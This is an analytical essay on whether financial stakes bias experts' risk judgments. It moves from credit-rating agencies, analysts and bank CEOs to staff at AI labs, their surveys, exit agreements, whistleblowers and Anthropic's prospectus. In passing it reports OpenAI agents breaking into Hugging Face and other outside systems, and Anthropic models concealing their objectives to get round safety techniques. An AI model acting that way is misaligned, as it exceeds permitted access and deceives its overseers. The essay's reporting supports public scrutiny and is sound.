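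*Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) attributes 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts. By October 2008 these CDOs had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had themselves arranged many CDOs, so the losses fell on sellers as well as buyers.

Ratings inflation continued after the crisis. Columbia Business School's *Inflated Private Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* reports that private ratings, which the agencies don't publish, are more inflated and less accurate than public ones. This finding may be relevant to AI, where many safety tests are also private.

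### Analysts who change jobs

Fees for ratings go to the agency, and its analysts may gain little from any single deal. But some analysts later join the companies they rated, at much higher pay. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) tracked such moves and compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they left, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but not to the other companies they covered.

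An analyst who was generally too optimistic would have inflated the other ratings as well. The pattern could still have an honest cause, because someone who admires a company may both rate it highly and want to work there. Whatever the motive, these ratings had become less informative, judging by market measures of the companies' credit quality.

Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found similar bias among analysts who assess shares rather than debt. In the year before they joined a company they covered, these analysts slanted their earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations.

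Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about how the prospect of a better job affects analysts' ratings. She linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt from 2000 to 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts went on to join a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. She measured accuracy using later corrections by Moody's separate surveillance team, and compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time.

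An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a bank job, a relative increase of 78%. The prospect of a bank job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Kempf estimated the effect of that prospect from sudden changes in the number of banking jobs and from the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, the accuracy of her ratings improved by 38% to 44%.

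Analysts who were optimistic in general were no more likely to be hired, but a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its own deals, which is consistent with the findings of Cornaggia and colleagues. So the prospect of an outside job can improve an analyst's work overall while biasing her judgment of the company she hopes to join. Kempf therefore prefers to ban analysts only from moving to companies they have recently rated, because a broader ban would weaken their incentive to be accurate.

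### Did the share analysts believe their own advice?

Investment banks help companies sell shares to the public and employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. In the 1990s, analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. A Morgan Stanley memo, which The Wall Street Journal published in 1992, set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

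The bank leading a share offering learns a lot about the company, so its analysts might be better informed as well as more biased. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested this on 391 companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. Analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on these companies in the year after they listed, 112 from the bank leading the offering and 102 from other brokers. The table gives the average return on the shares, compared with companies of similar size.

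| Period | Lead underwriter said "buy" | Another broker said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 days before | −1.6% | 4.1% |
| The three days around the recommendation | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | 13.1% |

Underwriters tended to recommend clients whose shares had been falling, which is when a client most needs help. Investors trusted their recommendations slightly less than other brokers', but the gap was much smaller than their record justified. For 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the recommended companies that the bank had not taken public did better than those it had. If the two groups had been equally good, 12 or more banks would show this result less than 1% of the time. The same banks could therefore judge a company well when they had not underwritten it.

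Michaely and Womack considered whether the analysts were sincere. A bank may win a company's business because its analyst already likes the company, or an analyst who has spent months on an offering may sincerely overrate it. They asked 26 finance professionals to choose between a sincere explanation and a deliberate conflict of interest. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who answered against their own interest. But the poll was small and measured opinions about other people's motives.

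Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, found a better test of whether analysts' optimism is sincere. Analysts publish buy or sell recommendations, which small investors follow, and earnings forecasts, which matter more to large investors. A company's managers like a strong "buy" recommendation, but they also like a low forecast, because they can then announce earnings that beat it. An analyst who sincerely overrates the company should be too optimistic in both.

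Among analysts whose banks had underwritten the company, by contrast, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative forecasts. Analysts without such ties did not show this pattern, although many of them individually seemed to slant their advice. The test can't show that an analyst was sincere, since one who gives both a high recommendation and a high forecast might believe them or might be hiding a slant. But the pattern is strong evidence that many of the analysts with ties knew their recommendations were too high. These analysts were closer to the policy manager in the first section, who believes the risk is 10% but tells a hearing it is remote, than to the engineer who has talked herself into 3%.

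### Owners of the rater and owners of the bank

*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines a closer parallel to equity stakes than analysts' bonuses or future jobs. After Moody's listed in 2000, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two had important stakes more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size of the stake and with how long they had held it.

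The analysts who assigned those ratings did not own the stakes, so the influence must have reached them through the company. Former Moody's employees told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm had become more concerned with revenue and market share after its stock market listing.

Bank chief executives are a closer match for AI founders, because they own shares in the company whose risks they judge. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied nearly 100 large American banks. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if owning shares made chief executives careful. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse.

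The bank chiefs also did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis. They lost at least $30 million on average, and the median loss was more than $5 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns sold his stake for $61 million in March 2008, though it had been worth around $1 billion in early 2007. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chiefs didn't foresee the collapse, because they would otherwise have tried to sell.

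Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that this ignores what executives had already taken home. By their count, the top five executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, an average of $280 million and $200 million per person. These sums were much larger than the value of the shares they had owned in 2000, so the executives ended the period far ahead even though both firms had collapsed.

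A bank chief who loses heavily when his bank fails may still have gambled deliberately. Suppose he owns $100 million of its shares, and a risky strategy adds $15 million a year to what he receives from bonuses and share sales. If the strategy has a 10% chance each year of destroying the bank, his average loss is $10 million a year, less than he gains. He could know the odds exactly and carry on, even though his losses would make him look like a victim if the bank failed.

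The two studies are compatible. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann show that pay made risk worth taking, at least at two firms, but a prudent person who foresaw no trouble would also have sold shares steadily over eight years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence counts against the idea that chief executives knew a crisis was imminent, but a chief who suspected trouble might still have kept their shares because a large sale would have alarmed the market. Their result is also weak evidence about whether the chiefs served the public, because lenders and taxpayers bear much of the loss when a heavily indebted bank fails.

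People's decisions about their own homes are more revealing than their trades in their employer's stock, because no vesting rule applies to a house and selling one sends no signal to the market. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, 2014) compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities with those of lawyers and of share analysts who did not cover housing. The mortgage managers did not sell before prices fell, and some groups of them bought more property during the boom. This suggests that they had confidence in the housing market their work was helping to inflate.

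This suggests that the managers held mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show why. Their pay may have made them optimistic, or the industry may have attracted people who were already confident about house prices.

### What employees believe about their own company

A few companies have let their staff bet on the company's future. Google began running internal prediction markets in 2005. Employees traded contracts on questions such as whether a product would launch on time, using a play currency that earned them chances to win prizes. If a contract pays 100 when the event happens and trades at 60, the traders together put the chance at about 60%.

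Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. Employees' market forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' own experts. The most notable flaw was optimism at Google, where outcomes good for the company happened less often than the prices implied.

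An earlier paper on the Google markets, by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers, found that this optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. The forecasts were already too high, so the extra optimism made them worse, even though a rising share price can carry real news about the company. This resembles the ownership experiments, in which owners overreacted to good news. The paper also found that newly hired employees were among the most optimistic, which fits a selection effect or early enthusiasm better than the size of their stakes, since new staff have had little time to vest.

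Google's employees could learn from their mistakes because they could see whether a product launched on time. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against the optimism, and the markets' errors shrank over time.

Retirement savings show what employees believe about their company when more of their own money is at stake. Many American employees, including Enron's, have put more of their savings into their employer's shares than an outsider would, although a careful saver would put in less because their salary already depends on the company. Shlomo Benartzi's *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001) compared companies by their share returns over the previous ten years. Employees at the worst performers put about 10% of their discretionary contributions into company stock, and employees at the best put in about 40%. The allocations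 did not predict how the shares did afterward, so employees had been wrong to treat past returns as a forecast.

Loyalty seems to add to this. In *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice* (2009), Lauren Cohen found that employees of stand-alone companies put about 10 percentage points more of their retirement money into company stock than employees of similar businesses inside conglomerates, whose shares also represent many other businesses. If the same holds in AI, staff at Anthropic should be more attached to their stock than staff at Google DeepMind, who receive Alphabet stock.

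Employees' confidence is sometimes justified. *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen, 2016) studied plans that let staff buy company shares at a discount. Companies whose employees bought more tended to have higher returns the following year. Staff may notice strong orders or a troubled project before investors do, so an outsider who dismissed all their beliefs about their company as biased would lose useful information.

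## What has been observed at AI companies themselves?

Researchers who studied bond ratings could compare two agencies' grades for the same bond, or one agency's grades before and after the sellers began to pay for them. In a good test at AI labs, researchers would similarly ask staff for private estimates of the same risks and compare people with large and small stakes, then ask the same people again after their shares vested or after they left. They would also compare companies that pay differently, such as Anthropic, whose staff own stock in a pure AI company, and Google DeepMind, whose staff own Alphabet shares. No published study is known to have made any of these comparisons.

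Anthropic would be a good place to test whether equity affects risk judgments, because two engineers with the same job there can have stakes that differ tenfold. But one survey might be too small to find an effect. If a large stake lowered people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points on average, and those estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 700 people with large stakes and 700 with small ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees answered, which is a typical response rate for AI researchers, there would be only about 800 respondents.

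Asking everyone twice would work better, because each person's first answer is a baseline for the second. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.9, researchers would need only about 140 people whose shares had vested in the meantime and 140 whose shares had not. Vesting dates depend on when people joined, so colleagues who read the same news reach them in different months. The weakness is that people know their vesting dates in advance and may start to feel like owners on their first day.

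### Surveys by employer

The closest evidence compares AI experts in companies with experts elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and other backgrounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. But most of the forecasts concern how quickly AI will improve and spread, not how dangerous it will be, and "industry" includes many companies that build no frontier models.

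The panel also expected much slower progress than the leaders of frontier labs did. Those leaders have far larger stakes than most of the panel, and a forecast of rapid progress helps them raise money. The leaders have also seen models that the panel hasn't.

Experts disagree more when asked about the companies themselves. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. Equity could explain the gap, but so could a selection effect or company staff knowing more about their employers' precautions.

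The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals took part, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. Worried researchers may still have been more likely to answer than calm ones with the same job and background. A sample of published authors may also miss many lab staff, because labs leave much of their best work unpublished.

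How a survey recruits its respondents can affect the results far more than any plausible effect of money. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the event's organisers put a similar question to their audience at Harvard, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the mean was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. If recruitment can produce a gap of 34 points, a difference of a few points between lab staff and academics is weak evidence about how shares affect risk estimates.

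Specialist surveys have the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on AI risk, including people from AI labs, governments, think tanks and universities. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves through a public form.

Experts may also disagree because some know more about AI safety than others. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Safety researchers at a lab could therefore be more worried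 than machine-learning professors, even if owning shares had made the researchers less worried than they would otherwise have been.

Surveys of lab staff alone are rarer. For a 2024 report to the US State Department, the firm Gladstone AI privately asked people at frontier labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects that year. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The firm called the estimates informal and probably subject to strong selection bias. They are still weak evidence against the idea that lab employees had all convinced themselves that they were safe.

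### What company researchers study

No known study compares the conclusions of company-sponsored and independent AI research, as the Cochrane review did for drug trials. Existing work mostly covers who funds AI research and what it studies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, declined.

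This pattern fits the concern that a stake can affect which questions people ask. Alignment research makes a model more useful to customers, while research on addictive features or misleading medical advice could produce evidence for a lawsuit. But companies may study such problems without publishing the results, and a scientist who fears human extinction would put alignment first even without a stake. The comparison doesn't show that company researchers reach more favourable answers than academics who study the same question.

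Universities are also an imperfect comparison group. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. Research grants are not shares, but the evidence from medicine suggests that smaller financial ties can also affect judgment.

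### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused, or exclude them from tender offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he said it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

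Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so and had his signature on them. OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity despite his refusal, though he had good reason to expect to lose it.

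Kokotajlo's case is good evidence that one person was willing to risk most of his wealth, but we can infer little from it about how many others would. The public learned of him because he refused to sign, while people who signed could not disclose that they had. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were content or had agreed to stay silent to keep their equity.

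The following month, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking labs not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The company had by then dropped its threat to vested equity, but they could still lose their jobs and unvested equity.

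### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic had granted him $4 million of stock at the May 2026 price, with an eighth vesting after six months. If he had waited until November, he would have received stock worth $500,000 at the May price and about $705,000 at the listing price, and he could then have resigned and issued the same warning.

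Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Coxon had also criticised OpenAI, in which he still held shares. If his warning affected the value of those shares, it probably lowered it.

His accusations were about the race between the labs more than any particular decision. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. In a post quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. This bears directly on whether money affects what people believe or only what they say.

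If he is right, these people resemble a milder version of the invented policy manager. But he named nobody, and others can't check private conversations. Some senior staff have been blunt in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another of Anthropic's research leaders, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going.

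Hubinger and Marks made these statements about two months before the company's listing and kept their jobs, so a stake in a lab doesn't stop everyone from calling the technology dangerous. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that would help build their own successors. He may well be right, but that view is also easier for an employee to express, because a warning about future superintelligence doesn't give customers a reason to stop buying this year's model.

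Employees who pass information to outsiders take a greater risk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that the public does not know what they shared, so it is unclear whether they were exposing a danger. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. An employee who asks an independent expert to look at an alarming result may therefore have no legal protection.

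### The employee letter and OpenAI's listing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of controlling the speed of frontier AI development. The total later reached 1,386. Many of the signers presumably own equity, which could lose value if the industry slowed down.

Still, the letter is better evidence of what staff believe than of what they would give up, because signers sacrificed much less than Coxon did by resigning. They kept their jobs and shares, and a lab can't easily punish hundreds of its own researchers at once. If every lab slowed down together, no signer's employer would lose ground to a rival, and the slowdown might even protect the leading labs from newcomers.

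The letter doesn't show what most staff believe, either. Its 1,386 signers were a minority of the people at the leading labs, since Anthropic alone had almost four times as many employees. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared their managers, or never got round to it. The letter could still change what staff are willing to admit. In Bénabou's model of group denial, bad news is easier to face when colleagues are facing it too, and the public count gives a worried engineer some idea of how many are.

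In September 2026, Altman said that safety made it a bad time to take OpenAI public. The delay inconvenienced employees who wanted to sell their shares, but it cost Altman little because he has no direct stake. OpenAI could also do without public investors, since it has raised $15 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait as well. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. The Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general were investigating. A prospectus would have had to describe all this to investors, who might have paid less for the shares. Altman's explanation could be sincere, but a chief executive who cared only about the share price might have made the same decision.

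### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed that autumn, and had to describe the dangers of its own products in its prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The table compares the company's language with what its leaders and staff have said elsewhere. Dario Amodei's estimate comes from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

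| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What its leaders and staff have said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Amodei: 10% to 25%. Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade |
| Readiness | Models may improve faster than the company can put safety measures in place | Hubinger: no plan yet |
| Who is worried | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Marks: developers believe that their technology could cause human extinction |
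| Commercial pressure | Success depends largely on building the best frontier models | Marks: commercial pressure is one reason companies keep going |

The two columns don't contradict each other, but the first is vaguer. None of the passages that journalists quoted gives a probability, so a reader could take "could pose" to mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) also quotes a sentence in which Anthropic limits the danger to AI systems that are "not developed and deployed responsibly". Investors might read this as a warning about other companies.

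Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice", and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

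Journalists got a different impression from Mowshowitz, and Mills calls the document unusually candid. They disagree partly because reporters pick the most striking lines out of 69,800 words, while Mowshowitz was judging how much space and emphasis those lines got. Some of the admissions are specific. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also acknowledged that concerns about existential risk had come from "within our organization", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Anthropic did not identify its chief executive as one of the people concerned.

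Securities law explains much of this language. US rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. Buyers can sue over serious omissions as well as false statements, and the directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares may be liable along with the company. Leaving out a danger can hurt a company far more than warning of too many. Long lists are therefore common, as Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A warning that protects the company from lawsuits is weak evidence that its leaders were willing to speak against their own interests.

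The law also affects how specific the warnings are. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as hypothetical when it had already happened, so Anthropic had good reason to disclose that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had little reason to state a probability of extinction, because investors can challenge an opinion in a prospectus if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, and the basis for a figure like 10% or 25% would be hard to defend in court. The founders and directors also may not agree on a number.

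The rules also explain why the prospectus includes so little about harm to everyone else. Its purpose is to protect people who buy shares, so it covers a disaster only insofar as the disaster damages the company. For example, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that inadequate safety measures could lead to accidents, regulation and harm to its reputation, and so "adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

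A lab whose staff owned no shares would probably have received similar advice from its lawyers, so the wording is weak evidence of whether equity changed anyone's judgment. The State of AI, a website that discussed the filing before it appeared, argued that talking about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic for years, because it set the company apart as the careful lab. The risk is greater now that the shares trade publicly, and investors can also sue over misleading statements in interviews and essays. If Amodei stops giving a figure for the chance of catastrophe, outsiders won't be able to tell whether he has become less worried, wants to protect the share price, or is following his lawyers' advice.

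## Do great wealth and a sense of mission weaken the pull of equity?

Some people argue that lab staff are already too rich for their shares to sway them. An engineer with $30 million, they say, won't shade a safety judgment to get another million. Others point out that many employees joined a lab because they wanted AI to go well, and that some have promised to give away much of their money. Either argument, if sound, would make the huge stakes at Anthropic less worrying than they look.

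### Does another million matter to someone with thirty?

Research on happiness supports the wealth argument less than people often assume. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving once their income passed about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who prompted people to rate their mood on their phones during the day, found that mood kept improving well beyond that income. Kahneman, Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers reported in 2023, after reanalysing the data, that mood plateaued only among the unhappiest fifth.

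Few people in those surveys were rich. Grant Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires for *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018) and found that those with more than $8 million to $10 million were modestly happier than the rest. Rich people may be happier for reasons other than money. Happiness is also an imperfect guide to motivation, because people can work hard for money that won't make them happier.

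Lotteries give better evidence on motivation, since chance decides who becomes rich. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut their annual earnings by about 1.1% of the prize, or roughly $11,000 a year for a $1 million win. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a cut of about 2.3% in American households, or roughly $23,000 a year for the same prize. Wealth does weaken the pull of a salary, but most winners of moderate prizes go on working. Most of a lab employee's fortune, unlike a lottery prize, depends on how well the employer does.

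The main weakness in the argument about "another million" is that a richer employee usually has more shares, so the same price movement changes her wealth by more dollars. Two hypothetical colleagues each have $2 million in the bank, but one has a $1 million stake in the lab and the other has a $30 million stake. If each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, a $1 million gift adds about nine times as much for the poorer one. But a 10% fall in the share price costs the poorer one $100,000 and the richer one $3 million.

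Whether the $3 million hurts more depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Economists often assume that this value is proportional to *w*^(−γ), where *w* is wealth and a larger γ means a faster decline. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated γ at 1.26 in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), using happiness surveys from more than 50 countries.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after wealth doubles | Richer colleague's loss of satisfaction, compared with the poorer one's |
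|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of what it was | 2.9 times as large |
| 1.26 | 42% | 1.6 times as large |
| 2 | 25% | 0.3 times as large |

With the survey estimate of γ, the richer colleague still has more at stake in the share price. The result reverses when γ reaches about 1.5, and nobody has good measurements of γ for people with tens of millions of dollars. So the wealth argument could be right, but only if money loses its value considerably faster for the rich than it seems to for everyone else.

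Company boards behave as though rich executives still respond to money if there is enough of it. Bo Becker's *Wealth and Executive Compensation* (2006) found that Swedish companies gave stronger financial incentives to chief executives who were already wealthier. The evidence is less clear on whether large stakes lead rich executives to misjudge or mislead. Jap Efendi, Anup Srivastava and Edward Swanson (2007) found that companies were much more likely to misstate their accounts when the chief executive held very valuable stock options. Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker (2010) compared chief executives in similar companies and found no such link.

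Equity has less pull on people whose wealth no longer depends on the lab. An engineer who has sold $10 million of shares and put the money in index funds can afford to lose her job over an objection, unlike a colleague whose $10 million hasn't vested.

### The employees who didn't sell

In February 2026 Anthropic was arranging a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Investors were ready to buy as much as $6 billion of stock, but employees sold only about $4.7 billion. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) takes this as a sign of confidence in the company, and adds that an expected stock-market listing gave staff a reason to wait.

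Employees might have kept their shares out of loyalty or because they expected the price to rise, and it rose more than threefold by the listing. Their decision to hold is slight evidence that they didn't already have all the money they wanted. Someone with $30 million in a single private company could have sold a third of it and been comfortable for life. By keeping it all, she accepted a large risk for the chance of much more. She might have had other reasons, such as a big tax bill or a plan to donate the shares.

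Whether she kept her shares out of loyalty or in hope of gain hardly matters for her judgments of risk, because she stands to gain or lose the same amount from a change in the share price either way.

### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic's leaders seem to share the worry that money could crowd out the mission. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) relays an Axios report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such large financial incentives could make it harder to keep staff committed to the mission.

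The question addresses the right problem, but it is a weak way to screen candidates. They don't yet own the stock, so they can easily say they could bear the loss. The press had also reported the question by August, and some applicants reportedly pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching. The answer matters more two years later, when an employee holds $10 million in shares and has to judge a borderline test result, and an interview can't test how she will judge it. The question may still deter people who want only the money.

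There is better evidence that some staff care about more than pay. When Meta was recruiting AI researchers with enormous pay packages in 2025, Amodei refused to match its offers and said some of his staff "wouldn't even talk" to Mark Zuckerberg, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's Why Anthropic Refuses to Offer 9-Figure Pay Like Meta*. He also said Anthropic had lost fewer people to Meta than other companies had. But Anthropic's share price rose almost sixfold between September 2025 and the listing, so staying paid well, and many employees may have expected a large gain.

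For others, a commitment to giving came long before the wealth. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Amodei became its 43rd member in 2010, while he was a student. Anthropic didn't exist then, so he could not have made the pledge to impress its investors. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who both warned publicly about extinction in September 2026, are also members. Still, 50 people is under 1% of Anthropic's current headcount.

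A sense of mission can also reinforce the pull of equity. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An employee who believes this sees each successful launch as a gain for safety as well as for the company. Her mission would restrain her only if she thought safety required the company to shrink. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". She also described an "echo chamber" in which people sincerely believe they are working for the good of humanity and may not ask the right questions.

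OpenAI's staff faced something like that test in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back in five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the employees held valuable equity and that his dismissal had endangered a valuation of more than $80 billion. The employees also had other reasons to back him, since the directors had explained very little.

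Anthropic doesn't rely only on its staff's motives. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested. Their power is narrower than the right to elect most of the board might suggest. According to Boston 25 News, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and helps nominate the seventh. That director can be appointed or removed only with the consent of a committee that the founders, who hold billions of dollars in stock, are expected to control.

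### What Anthropic's people have promised to give

The largest pledge, made by all seven Anthropic founders, is also the least binding. They have promised 80% of their equity to charity, or about $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that the founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. A founder who gave away the full 80% would still have about $4 billion, more than 90 times the average employee's stake. The founders also hold a special voting share, so they wouldn't have to give up control.

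Other rich people's promises to give away their wealth are a reason for some doubt. Under the Giving Pledge, billionaires promise to give away at least half of theirs. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that 32 of the original American signers were still billionaires and that their combined wealth had more than doubled since 2010, even after inflation. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster, because they think the technology is both very dangerous and very promising.

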